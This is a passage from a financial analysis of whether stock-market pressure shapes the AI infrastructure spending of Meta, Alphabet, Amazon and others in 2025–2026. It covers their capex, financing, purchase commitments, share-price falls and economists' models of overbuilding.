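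If the stock market changed Meta's behaviour, the change is easier to see outside its building plans. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026 and said in October that it would move money out of its loss-making virtual-reality business. It also began to consider selling computing capacity. Its shares rose 9% on 1 July after a report that it planned to do so (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services*), and Zuckerberg confirmed the idea eight days later (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg*). So investors were responding to the prospect of outside customers, not to a bigger spending figure.

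### Why Zuckerberg prefers to overbuild

Zuckerberg has said that AI might be a bubble. In September 2025 he told an interviewer that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Fortune, 2025). If superintelligence (AI that outperforms people) arrives early, a company that built too slowly would miss it.

The argument depends on how likely that is and how much Meta would lose. Suppose that the extra capacity costs $200 billion and is worthless unless superintelligence comes early, which has probability *p*. If missing it would cost Meta *L*, building pays when

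*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × 200

If *p* is 10%, *L* has to exceed $1.8 trillion, about what Meta was worth in October 2026. The threshold falls to $600 billion if *p* is 25%.

Zuckerberg would reply that surplus capacity would still have value. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he said that Meta could use it to improve its recommendations and ads, or sell it to the outsiders who asked for computing almost every week. In the very worst case, he said, Meta would have built a couple of years too early and would grow into the capacity. If a quarter of the chips wear out each year, they lose 44% of their value in two idle years, so the loss on $200 billion of chips would be nearer $90 billion. At a *p* of 10%, *L* then only has to exceed about $800 billion.

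The weakest part of this reply is the claim that Meta could sell its surplus computing. Meta would most likely have a surplus when Amazon, Microsoft and the neoclouds did too, so it would have to sell into a falling market.

The advertising business is a better fallback. Meta said on the same call that AI recommendations had led people to spend 5% more time on Facebook, and that a new model for choosing ads had raised conversions on Instagram, such as purchases, by more than 2% in tests. Its finance chief, Susan Li, said the company could profitably use more capacity than it had. Outsiders can't check these claims as they could a cloud company's signed contracts, but Meta's revenue did grow 26% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $64.6 billion.

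By the earlier payback formula, $140 billion of capex with a six-year life has to bring in about $45 billion a year. Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $13.4 billion higher than a year earlier, or $53 billion at a yearly rate, which is enough if AI spending caused all of the growth. But Meta's revenue also grew by 22% in 2024, when its capex was $39 billion. If only the growth above 22% counts, the new spending has brought in about $8 billion a year. The true figure is probably between $8 billion and $53 billion, since AI was already improving the ads in 2024 and much of the new equipment isn't running yet.

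Most of the increase isn't for ads. Li said that every kind of spending would grow in 2026, but that the needs of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds Meta's most advanced models, would grow most. The group makes the Muse models. The personal agent Muse, which does tasks for its users, came out in August 2026 and had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by October.

Meta expects Muse to become profitable but has given no date. The company told investors in October that Muse needs a great deal of computing to run, and that it expects Muse to be more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, according to Platformonomics. Muse would then be profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale", and highly profitable if a few more years of rapid improvement followed. But if a task that costs $1 today costs 10 cents next year and people ask for ten times as many,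 Meta's computing bill stays the same. Profit would then depend on what Meta can charge, and it has little revenue from Muse so far.

Current demand explains part of Meta's spending, through advertising, and expected demand explains more. Zuckerberg's fear of being late is also consistent with a race against other developers. None of these explanations requires a high share price.

### What founder control changes

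Under Polk and Sapienza's formula, managers have more reason to cater to investors when shareholders sell quickly. Zuckerberg has held his stake for two decades and nobody can outvote him, so the formula would give today's share price very little weight in his decisions. Meta's response to the October 2025 fall in its share price is consistent with that. But an overconfident founder would respond the same way, and Zuckerberg's voting control protects him from shareholders who would correct his mistakes as well as from impatient ones.

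In October 2026 Meta announced a new class of nonvoting shares. It could use them to buy companies, recruit AI researchers or raise cash without weakening Zuckerberg's control, according to Hoffman (2026), *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*. Keeping that control does not seem to have been holding back spending on data centres, because Meta could already have raised about $700 billion before Zuckerberg lost his majority, according to a filing described in Gerut (2026), *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*. He holds 60.6% of the votes, and his share would fall to half only if new shares added about 21% to the total number of votes.

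A California wealth tax may be a more immediate reason for the change. Gioino reports that the tax could have cost Zuckerberg about $12 billion, and that paying it would have meant selling the shares that give him control. The new share class lets him sell shares and keep his votes. He therefore has more to gain from a high share price this year, which removes one of the best reasons to think he ignores it.

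Rijo (2026) argues in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* that Meta will need to raise a very large amount of outside money, possibly as early as autumn 2026. Meta's operations brought in $32 billion to $33 billion in each of the first three quarters of 2026, while its quarterly capex rose from $19.8 billion to $34.9 billion. To reach its forecast, it has to spend another $49 billion to $59 billion in the fourth quarter. If operations bring in $33 billion again, it will be $16 billion to $26 billion short, though the Christmas advertising season should narrow the gap.

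Meta can cover that from its cash, so "must" is too strong for this autumn. A year at that rate would cost $64 billion to $104 billion, and a few such years, or one much larger budget, would reach Rijo's total. Meta's share price would then begin to affect what it can afford, as Oracle's and CoreWeave's already do. Even then, a fall in the price would make raising money more expensive but wouldn't prevent it. To raise $100 billion, Meta would have to sell 5.6% of the company at a value of $1.8 trillion, and 11% at half that value.

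### The data centres Meta partly owns

Meta's Louisiana joint venture with Blue Owl has a smaller counterpart in Texas. The two projects should cost $41 billion. Meta owns 20% of each and has promised 20% of the money, about $8 billion, so outside investors must provide the other $33 billion. Meta will rent the finished sites, starting in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana, according to Platformonomics.

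That $33 billion is not counted in Meta's capex. Spread over three years, it would be about $11 billion a year, or 8% of what Meta plans to spend in 2026. The reduction in capex is smaller than the size of the sites suggests, because in Louisiana the venture pays for buildings, power and cooling, and Meta still has to buy the servers. Meta will pay for the buildings through rent, which will reduce its profit and free cash flow from 2028 on.

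The venture may calm investors by making Meta's capex figure smaller, but it also limits Meta's commitment to the site. Meta's first lease in Louisiana lasts only four years, with options to renew. If Meta leaves and the site has lost value, it owes the venture a payment up to a fixed limit, and the investors bear any further loss. Li said such partnerships gave Meta "option value for future compute needs", which is sensible to pay for if Meta doesn't know how much computing it will want in the 2030s. Uncertainty about demand explains the arrangement at least as well as a wish to manage the share price does.

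### Apple, which hardly joined in

| | Meta | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Period for the company figures | 2025 | Year to September 2025 |
| Capex | $72.2 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Capex as a share of revenue | 36% | 3% |
| Share buybacks | $26.2 billion | $90.7 billion |
| Share price, first half of 2025 | +26% | −18% |
| Share price, second half of 2025 | −11% | +33% |
| Share-based pay | $20.4 billion | $12.9 billion |
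| Share-based pay as a share of revenue | 10% | 3% |

Apple has the money to build on Meta's scale. It spent seven times as much buying back its own shares as it did on buildings and equipment. It has relied on other companies for the most capable AI models instead of racing to build the best one itself. Its assistant Siri can pass questions to ChatGPT, and in January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for this. Google's capex therefore includes some of the computing that Apple's customers use, and Apple's own capex understates how much AI computing it needs.

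Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, had a language model read large companies' annual reports and score how deeply each one used AI, from 1 to 5. Since 2023, all of the "Magnificent Seven" leading American technology companies (the four hyperscalers, Nvidia, Tesla and Apple) except Apple have scored 5. Yu and colleagues also found that technology companies with a higher *q* used AI more, as the share-price account would predict, but they do not say which causes which. Investors may instead be paying more for companies that use AI well.

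Apple doesn't fit that account well. At the end of September 2025 its *q*, the market value of its shares plus its debts and other liabilities divided by the book value of its assets, was about 11. Meta's was about 6. If a high *q* on its own made companies build, Apple should have been building more than Meta. It wasn't, presumably because investors were paying for the iPhone and the habits of its owners, which a data centre can't reproduce. A company's overall *q* is therefore a poor guide to what its next building would earn.

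### Did investors punish the company that spent less?

The catering explanation holds only if investors penalize companies that spend little on AI infrastructure. If a company could sit out the boom without hurting its share price, its rivals wouldn't need to build to protect theirs.

In the first half of 2025, investors seemed to favor heavy AI spending. Apple's shares fell while Meta's soared, and investors complained that Apple was behind in AI, especially after it delayed a more capable Siri in March. But Apple also faced President Trump's tariffs, which threatened to raise the price of iPhones, most of which it makes in Asia. And if a judge banned Google's payments to be the default search engine on Apple devices, Apple would lose roughly $20 billion a year.

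Both threats eased in August and September, the new iPhones sold well, and Apple's shares recovered. Apple's AI models still hadn't caught up, and its capex was still about 3% of revenue. Meta had kept increasing its spending, but its shares lost ground. Over the whole year, Meta's shares gained 13% and Apple's 9%, a small difference given that Meta spent $60 billion more.

Apple's shares rose at times when investors took fright about AI. On the day of the DeepSeek shock in January 2025, Apple rose 3% and Meta rose 2%, perhaps because cheaper AI helps any company that uses a lot of it. Apple was slightly up on the day Meta lost 11% that October, and in November it gained 3% while Nvidia lost 13%. Apple had become a refuge for investors worried about AI spending. By December, investors were judging how much revenue each company earned for its spending, Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence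 told Axios. Axios put Meta's planned capex at nearly half of its revenue and Google's at about a quarter.

Investors punished Apple only briefly, if at all, and more for lacking a good AI product than for lacking data centres. Apple could fix that by renting a model for about $1 billion a year. If Meta's managers had only wanted to reassure investors, they could have done the same. Apple isn't a perfect comparison, because it sells devices and wouldn't lose its main business if another company had the best model, while Meta fears that AI agents could come between it and its users. But Apple's case does show that a very large company could avoid heavy spending on AI infrastructure without lasting harm to its share price.

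### Executives' pay

Apple ties its executives' pay to its share price. Tim Cook, its chief executive in 2025, received $74.3 million that year, including a $57.5 million share award, according to the company's filings. Three quarters of the award depended on how Apple's shares performed over three years against those of other S&P 500 companies. If share-based pay pushed executives to spend on AI whenever investors were excited about it, it should have pushed Apple's executives to do so in 2025.

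Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 and no new share awards. His stake, worth about $230 billion in October 2026, matters far more than any award could. The 7% fall in the share price that month cost him roughly $16 billion on paper. He has a much larger interest in the price than Cook, but he can wait for it to rise. In 2025, Meta awarded other top executives shares that they receive in instalments over four years if they stay. This gives them a reason to want a high price over several years, but none of them can overrule Zuckerberg.

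The company-wide totals in the table are a poor guide to executives' motives, because most of the money goes to ordinary staff. Meta's came to about $259,000 per employee and Apple's to about $77,000, partly because Apple employs tens of thousands of people in shops. Meta's total rose by 52% in the first half of 2026. Meta had said in late 2025 that pay was growing because it was hiring AI specialists, so the AI push was probably raising share-based pay, rather than share-based pay driving the AI push.

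Share-based pay does help fund the data centres, however. It is an expense, but granting shares uses no cash, which leaves more for chips. In the first half of 2026 Meta reported free cash flow of $13.2 billion and share-based pay of $13.7 billion. Had it paid its staff that amount in cash instead, it would have had no free cash flow. The free cash flow figure also doesn't deduct the $8.7 billion that Meta paid in tax on employees' behalf when their shares vested. If the share price fell by half and stayed there, Meta would have to grant twice as many shares to keep the same engineers, or pay them with money it now spends on equipment.

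## Alphabet and Amazon in late 2026: sales rose and shares fell

Zuckerberg can ignore unhappy shareholders because they can't outvote him. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have the same protection at Alphabet. Andy Jassy has no such protection at Amazon, so if worry about the share price shapes any hyperscaler's building plans, it should shape Amazon's.

Alphabet and Amazon both reported results in the last days of October 2026. Their cloud sales were growing very fast, but their shares fell. The figures below come mainly from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) and Herrera's *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (2026).

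| Third quarter of 2026 | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | $30.7 billion, up 103% | $46.0 billion, up 39.3% |
| Advertising | Search up 12%; analysts expected 15% | Up 12%, below forecasts |
| Total revenue | $127.6 billion, below forecasts | $201.9 billion, slightly below forecasts |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Capex forecast for 2026 | $195–205 billion, unchanged | About $220 billion, unchanged |
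| Share price | Almost −13% the next day | About −7% in late trading |

### Why the shares fell

Alphabet had its worst day ever on the stock market, losing about $500 billion in value. Investors learned little that day about its spending, the obvious possible cause. Its capex forecast for 2026 hadn't changed, and it had said since the spring that capex would rise significantly in 2027. The main new figure was for purchase commitments, which had grown by $113 billion since June. Even if investors expected the whole increase to be wasted, that would explain less than a quarter of the loss.

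Growth in search revenue slowed in the third quarter, after reaching 19% in the first and 17% in the second. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people clicked on Google's ads only 8% more often than a year earlier, compared with 11% more over the first nine months. Some investors feared that people were starting to ask AI assistants instead of searching. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, but Google earns money only from searches that lead to an ad click.

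The shortfall against analysts' forecasts was only about $1.7 billion for the quarter, or $7 billion a year. That looks tiny beside $500 billion, but a share price depends on growth far into the future. In a simple model, investors value a business at next year's cash divided by the gap between the return they want and the growth they expect. Suppose they want 8% a year and expect 5% growth for ever. They pay

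1 / (0.08 − 0.05) ≈ 33 times next year's cash

If investors lower their growth forecast by half a point, to 4.5%, they pay about 29 times, which is 14% less. That is enough to produce a fall like Alphabet's.

Spending may still have contributed to the fall in Alphabet's shares, because search pays for most of it. Google's services business, which includes search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $39.2 billion in the quarter. Capex was $51.4 billion, or 121% of the cash from Alphabet's operations, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). If the outlook for search weakens, Alphabet will need outside money for longer.

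However, part of the cash shortfall was due to timing. Customers' unpaid bills, tax payments, inventory and similar items used $17.4 billion, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. Without that swing, free cash flow would have been about $12 billion.

The July fall in Alphabet's shares is better evidence of how investors view the capex itself. Alphabet raised its 2026 capex forecast to $195–205 billion, when analysts had expected $187.8 billion (S&P Global, 2026). The shares fell 7%, although search was still growing by 17% and cloud revenue by 82%. Alphabet also warned of pressure on its profit margins that day, so capex may not explain the whole fall. In October the shares fell almost twice as far with the spending forecast unchanged, so search is the more likely cause of most of that fall.

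The fall in Amazon's shares is harder to explain because it had several possible causes. AWS beat forecasts, but advertising missed them, and the company's profit forecast for the Christmas quarter was lower than analysts had hoped. Moving Prime Day into the second quarter also took some sales out of the third. However, Amazon's cash position had deteriorated more than anyone else's, with free cash flow of −$42.4 billion over the twelve months to September, compared with +$14.8 billion a year before. Spending probably weighed more on Amazon's shares than on Alphabet's, but the size of the effect can't be estimated reliably.

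October 2026 is a better test of the funding explanation than of catering, because a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, whatever caused the fall. The catering explanation depends on why the shares fell. If investors marked Alphabet down because of search, a manager who caters to them has no reason to cut data centres, and might even build more to defend search with better AI.

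### Amazon's plan since February

In February, Amazon announced plans to spend $200 billion on capex in 2026, and its shares fell. The plan was about 50% more than the $132 billion in cash it spent on capex in 2025. Amazon's operations generated $139.5 billion of cash in 2025, and would have to generate 43% more in 2026 to cover the plan.

Amazon went ahead despite investors' objections. In July it raised its spending forecast to $220 billion to cover more expensive memory chips. In October it kept that forecast and said it expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Investors had first objected almost nine months earlier, so Jassy had had time to scale back the 2027 plan.

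Jassy gave analysts two reasons to keep spending. He called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that spreading the capex over 25 years would be more convenient, but the opportunity wouldn't last that long. He also said that customers who buy AI from AWS end up buying more of its ordinary computing, storage and networking, according to Platformonomics. This second claim makes AI sales look more valuable than they are on their own, and outsiders can't check it because Amazon doesn't publish the split between AI and other AWS sales.

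Jassy's forecast that AWS will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 matters more, because the plan pays off only if something like it comes true. AWS spent $51.1 billion on capex in the third quarter, or $204 billion at a yearly rate. With a six-year life, the earlier payback formula gives the revenue that this equipment must bring in:

204 × 0.32 ≈ $65 billion a year

AWS now sells $184 billion a year, so 40% growth would add $74 billion, which is enough. 20% growth would add only $37 billion. If the equipment lasted just three years, AWS would need about $98 billion in added sales, and even 40% growth would fall short.

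Jassy's longer-term forecast, that AWS will become a trillion-dollar business in five to ten years, leaves much more room for error. AWS would have to grow by 40% a year to get there in five years, but only about 18% a year to get there in ten.

AWS depends less on a single AI developer than Oracle does. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Herrera. That averages $11 billion a year, or about 6% of AWS's current sales. Some of this money came from Amazon, which has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more.

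"We can fund this plan," Jassy told analysts. Amazon's operations still bring in a lot of cash, and a company of its size can borrow easily. But it spent $42 billion more than it earned in a year and intends to spend more in the next, so lenders' opinion of it matters more than it did in 2025.

### How Alphabet paid for 2026

Alphabet spent most of the past decade buying back its own shares. In 2026 it stopped, and then started selling them.

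On 1 June Alphabet announced share offerings of $80 billion, which Bloomberg's *Alphabet to Raise $80 Billion in Equity for AI Spending* (2026) described as one of the largest equity deals ever. Investors wanted more shares than the company had offered, and the total grew to about $90 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026). About $10 billion came from Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company that Warren Buffett ran until recently.

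Part of the $90 billion has little to do with data centres. When Alphabet pays employees in shares, it uses its own cash to settle the tax they owe. It now plans to raise that cash by gradually selling up to $40 billion of new shares on the stock market. Alphabet (2026) expected about $30 billion of this to go on employees' taxes in 2026. Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* therefore put the real size of the original $80 billion deal at $50 billion.

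The first-half figures below come from the July quarterly report by Alphabet (2026), and the third-quarter figures from Rijo.

| Money raised by Alphabet in 2026, $ billion | First half | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 51.8 | 28.7 |
| Ordinary shares, including Berkshire's | 30.5 | 12.4 |
| Convertible preferred shares | 19.0 | – |
| Total | 101.3 | 41.1 |

The convertible preferred shares pay 6.25% a year and turn into ordinary shares in May 2029. Alphabet sold bonds in six currencies, including a 100-year sterling bond. The bonds pay a fixed rate, so a later rise in market rates won't increase Alphabet's interest costs on them.

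Alphabet raised about $142 billion in nine months, before subtracting repayments of old debt. Over the same period, it spent $132 billion on capex, only about $5 billion more than the $127 billion in cash its operations brought in. It also bought the security company Wiz for $29.5 billion and the energy developer Intersect for $5.9 billion. Even with these purchases, it raised far more than it immediately needed, and at the end of June it had $242.5 billion in cash and securities.

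This looks quite like Stein's advice to patient managers to sell overpriced shares and keep the money safe. Nobody outside Alphabet knows whether its managers thought the shares were overpriced, and they said the money would help to pay for AI computing. But Alphabet sold at a good time, getting about $353 on average for ordinary shares in June. The shares closed at $324.89 just before the October results, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), and fell to roughly $283 the next day. That left Berkshire with a paper loss of about a fifth of its June investment.

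Alphabet's high share price more likely affected how it financed its capex plan than how large the plan was. Before it announced the share sale, it had forecast capex of $180–190 billion for 2026 and a significant increase in 2027. It raised the 2026 forecast by $15 billion in July, but mainly because suppliers were delivering faster. Alphabet also had enough cash to pay for all of its 2026 capex without selling shares.

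The fall in October makes little difference to what Alphabet can afford. In June it sold 86 million ordinary shares for $30.5 billion. At $283 it would have had to sell about 108 million to raise the same amount, and the extra 22 million are about 0.2% of the company. Shareholders disliked even the June sale, and the shares opened 3.5% lower the day after the announcement, according to Diya TV's *Alphabet announces $80 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure* (2026). But Alphabet is worth more than $3 trillion, so it can raise $50 billion by selling new shares equal to about 1.5% of the company.

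Alphabet can also afford to borrow. It paid $1.3 billion of interest in the second quarter, about five times as much as a year earlier, but only about 3% of its operating profit. CoreWeave's interest bill, by comparison, is four times its operating income. Alphabet has come to rely partly on outside money in 2026, but only a much deeper fall in its shares, or a credit squeeze that reached even the safest borrowers, would stop it building.

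### Commitments and the delay before spending falls

At the end of September, Alphabet had commitments to buy $924.4 billion of goods and services. Most of this was for chips, servers and other equipment, including the AI chips it resells to customers. The rest included electricity and video rights. The table compares the growth of these commitments with the growth of the business.

| Alphabet, 2026 | Cloud growth over a year | Search growth over a year | Capex in the quarter | Purchase commitments at the end |
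|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 63% | 19% | $35.7 billion | Over $311 billion |
| Second quarter | 82% | 17% | $44.9 billion | $811.0 billion |
| Third quarter | 103% | 12% | $51.4 billion | $924.4 billion |

Alphabet's contracted spending commitments rose by nearly $500 billion over three months in the spring, according to Shopifreaks' *Alphabet's contracted future spending commitments reach $811B at the end of June* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Alphabet sold shares in the same quarter, when investors valued it at about $4.5 trillion. A company that can raise money that easily might well sign bigger contracts.

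But Google's cloud customers signed with Google before Google signed with its suppliers. The cloud backlog nearly doubled in the first quarter, to more than $460 billion, and Pichai said in July on Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that the company was still short of capacity. Some of those customers aren't fully independent of Google, which is an investor in Anthropic. Alphabet's backlog, which had reached $567.7 billion by the end of September, also includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake. Alphabet's purchase commitments are now about 1.6 times its backlog, so much of what it has agreed to buy is for its own products or for customers it expects to win.

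Commitments like these delay the effect of a share price on spending. A company reserves chips and power, sometimes years ahead, and the purchase counts as capex when the supplier delivers. Alphabet says it can take months or years more for the equipment to go into service. A fall in the share price can easily change what a company reserves, but by delivery the company usually has to pay.

Suppose a company spent $200 billion this year, plans to spend $280 billion next year, and has already signed contracts for 80% of that plan. Its share price then halves, and the managers cancel everything they can. They still have to spend $224 billion, 12% more than this year. The managers have cut $56 billion in response to the crash, but because spending still rises, an outsider might conclude that share prices don't matter. The full effect of the cut would show only in the year after, for which the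 company has signed contracts for less spending.

Alphabet has more flexibility than one would expect from the $924 billion. At the end of June it had to pay $200.7 billion of its commitments within a year. It still had about $119 billion of its 2026 capex plan to spend, which leaves at most $81 billion of those commitments for the first half of 2027. That is about what it spent in the first half of 2026, and it plans to spend much more in 2027. The minimum capex is lower still, because some of the $200.7 billion is for electricity, video rights and chips for resale. So Alphabet could have held its spending in early 2027 roughly flat, but it couldn't have cut very far.

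The other $610 billion falls due later. Spread over five years, it comes to $122 billion a year, about 60% of Alphabet's 2026 capex. A buyer can sometimes delay deliveries, pay to cancel an order or resell what it doesn't need, but these options help least when all the other buyers want to do the same.

Alphabet has also guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' data-centre and power-equipment costs, up from about $51 billion in June. If a tenant of one of those data centres can't pay, Alphabet has to cover the payments, and it may then take over the lease or sublet the building. Tenants would be most likely to default if demand for AI fell, so Alphabet could end up paying for extra data centres when it wanted fewer.

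### The market falls of October and November

Amazon published its results on Thursday 29 October. The next day the Nasdaq index, which contains most large American technology companies, fell 2.9%, and the broader S&P 500 fell 1.8%. The hundred largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq lost a combined market value of more than $1 trillion. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the fall to AI spending and part to a poor forecast from the chip maker Intel.

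A bigger shock followed the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. On Thursday 5 November the Nasdaq was down 5.4% in afternoon trading, according to *AI bubble fears* (Burton, 2026). The S&P 500 had its worst day since the tariff scare of April 2025. Investors sold chip and data-centre shares because they feared the new Congress would restrict data-centre construction. Shares recovered some of the loss the next day.

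The November fall in share prices is a poor test of whether they drive spending. If Congress limits data centres, companies will build less because of the law, and share prices will have fallen earlier only because investors expected it.

Fund managers whom Burton interviewed just before the election already expected spending to slow. Tim Nyland of Synergy Asset Management thought the growth rate of AI capex had peaked in the third quarter but didn't expect spending itself to fall. Consistent with that view, analysts' consensus forecasts imply that capex at the four hyperscalers will grow about 42% in 2027, compared with roughly 75% in 2026, though the increase in dollars is about the same in both years.

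Omar Aguilar of Schwab Asset Management went further and said that some technology companies were already reducing their capex. Burton's article doesn't name them. Of the four hyperscalers, only Microsoft has lowered its capex forecast. It did so because of timing and accounting, and its spending is still rising. CoreWeave, which reported its results after shares fell in November, raised its capex plan.

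Alphabet and Amazon normally change their forecasts only when they report results, and their next reports are due around the start of February 2027. The fact that neither company announced a cut in November or early December is therefore very weak evidence that they will ignore the falls in their share prices.

### Has there been enough time?

Alphabet and Amazon kept building after their shares fell. Their managers may not cater to the stock market, or they may have changed their minds and the change hasn't shown up yet.

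The delay can explain why capex is still rising, but not why both companies promise more for 2027. A manager who wanted to calm investors could have done so in October just by saying that spending would level off. Jassy and Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said it would rise, while their companies' cash flow was negative. But they were speaking on the results calls, before either had seen how badly the shares would do.

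The earlier falls are better evidence because the companies have had time to respond to investors who disliked their plans, Amazon since February and Alphabet since July. Between July and September, after its shares had fallen 7% on a higher spending forecast, Alphabet's commitments grew by $113 billion. Deliveries of equipment it had already ordered reduce that total, so it may have signed as much as $160 billion of new contracts, none of which it was forced to sign.

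That is far less than the nearly $500 billion in the spring. Some of the slowdown could be caution after the shares fell in July. But companies tend to sign long supply contracts in bursts, and Alphabet had just secured several years of equipment, so one slower quarter is weak evidence of its motives.

The telecoms bust shows that spending can fall long after share prices do. Telecoms share prices peaked in March 2000, but Lucent's annual sales didn't fall until the financial year that ended in September 2001. If AI companies took as long to respond, the October and November falls wouldn't affect their spending until the second half of 2027 or 2028. So even nine months of Amazon ignoring its shareholders doesn't prove that share prices have no effect on its spending. But the carriers that cut back in 2001 had run out of money or customers, whereas Google's and Amazon's cloud sales growth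 is speeding up.

On balance, the evidence since February counts against catering at both companies, and the October and November share price falls add little to that evidence so far. The funding explanation is still possible, particularly for Amazon, which has the largest cash deficit of the four companies. Alphabet's year-end accounts should provide evidence before any change in its capex is visible. If its purchase commitments shrink while its cloud revenue is still doubling, investors probably influenced the decision. If cloud orders slow as well, weaker demand will be the simpler explanation.

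## Estimates for the whole industry

Alphabet and Amazon report results only four times a year, so the evidence about each company comes from a few falls in its share price and what its managers did next. Economists have also tried to explain the whole industry's spending. In 2026 they calculated how much rival firms would overbuild, worked out what managers must believe to spend so much, counted optimistic words on earnings calls, and compared the shares of more than a thousand companies.

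### Overbuilding with correct share prices

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, has published a model of the boom, *The AI investment race*, in which firms compete for a few dominant positions that bring most of the revenue.

A simpler contest with invented numbers shows why the firms overbuild. Four identical firms divide the industry's revenue in proportion to what each has spent on data centres. If they spend *X* billion dollars in total, they earn

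revenue = 20 × √*X*

so spending four times as much only doubles the revenue. Their combined profit is highest when they spend $100 billion, or $25 billion each, and earn $200 billion.

If one of the four firms now spends another $1 billion, industry revenue would rise by about $1 billion, which only covers the cost. But the firm would also own a larger share of the capacity, so its own revenue would rise by about $1.75 billion, while its rivals' combined revenue would fall by about $0.75 billion. All four firms therefore keep building until an extra $1 billion of spending brings the firm that spends it only $1 billion in revenue.

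| | Best for the four together | After the race |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $100 billion | $306 billion |
| Total revenue | $200 billion | $350 billion |
| Total profit | $100 billion | $44 billion |
| What one firm's next $1 billion adds to industry revenue | $1 billion | $0.57 billion |
| What it adds to that firm's own revenue | $1.75 billion | $1 billion |

Everybody in this example forecasts correctly. Investors could price all four firms perfectly, and the firms would still spend three times too much.

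The BIS model also includes debt and suppliers' stakes in their customers. Using figures from company accounts and disclosed deals, it estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level on cautious assumptions, and about three times if demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when prices fall. In the simple contest, too, firms overspend less when demand is more elastic. If quadrupling spending multiplied revenue by 2.8 instead of 2, the firms would overspend by a factor of 2.4 instead of 3, because more of each firm's new revenue would come from new customers and less from its rivals.

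The four hyperscalers plan to spend roughly $550 billion on AI in 2026. If that is 1.5 times the efficient level, a third of it, or about $180 billion, would be surplus. If it is three times the efficient level, the surplus would be about $370 billion.

Finance makes the investment race more dangerous, though the race can start without it. In the BIS model, firms use debt and circular financing to commit money early and gain a head start, which makes a bust more likely. If one firm fails, losses can spread to firms that lent to it or own part of it. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* adds that shortages can worsen the overbuilding, because firms sign long contracts to secure scarce chips and power. Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments may partly reflect this.

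The report also uses a contest model to estimate what the industry would have left after paying for its equipment and debts. This surplus shrinks as competition pushes up spending. It can become negative if AI turns out to be half as productive as expected and some of the funding disappears.

These estimates depend on the assumption that a few winners will take most of the market. There is some reason to doubt this, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue went from less than half of OpenAI's in the autumn of 2025 to well above it a year later, and businesses can switch between models fairly easily. But firms could still race if their managers expect only a few winners. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which investing heavily is each firm's best choice whatever the others do. Not every manager sees it that way, since Apple stayed out and Microsoft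 gave up leases that Google and Meta then took over.

Competition can also lead to too little investment. A company that develops a better model can't charge customers for everything they gain from it, and rivals soon copy its ideas. Whether the industry is building too much depends on which effect is stronger, and nobody can observe the efficient level of investment directly.

### What managers must believe

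Wachter and Wachter reached their 2.7-fold productivity gain from the opposite assumption, that firms are spending sensibly. In their model, the capital a firm wants is proportional to

productivity × (1 / (required return + yearly wear))^1.5

The required return, which is what investors demand each year, is set at 15%, and yearly wear at 25%. If neither changes, the bracket that combines them is the same before and after the boom, so any rise in the capital firms want must come from productivity.

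High share prices make this assumption doubtful, because share prices can be high when investors accept a lower return. If the required return fell from 15% to 10%, firms would want (0.40 / 0.35)^1.5 ≈ 1.22 times as much capital with no change in productivity, and the implied productivity gain would shrink from 2.7 to 2.2. To explain the whole surge, the required return would have to fall to about minus 4%. Chips wear out so quickly that the required return is a fairly small part of the cost of using them. It is a larger part for buildings. If only 4% of buildings wore out each year, the same fall in the required return would make firms want 58% more capital.

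In this model, cheap funding can explain some of the spending but not most of it. Wachter and Wachter also argue that the required return, if anything, rose during the boom.

Catering is harder to rule out, because the arithmetic gives the same answer whatever managers' motives are.

Wachter and Wachter accept that a race would inflate the figure. To try to limit this effect, they repeat the calculation for each firm as though it expected to be the only survivor. The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The last is the five firms' combined capex in 2022 divided by each firm's own.

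| | Capex in 2022, $ billion | Capex 2024–2027, $ billion | Implied productivity gain | Capital needed to serve all five firms' 2022 customers, as a multiple of the firm's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1 | 31 |

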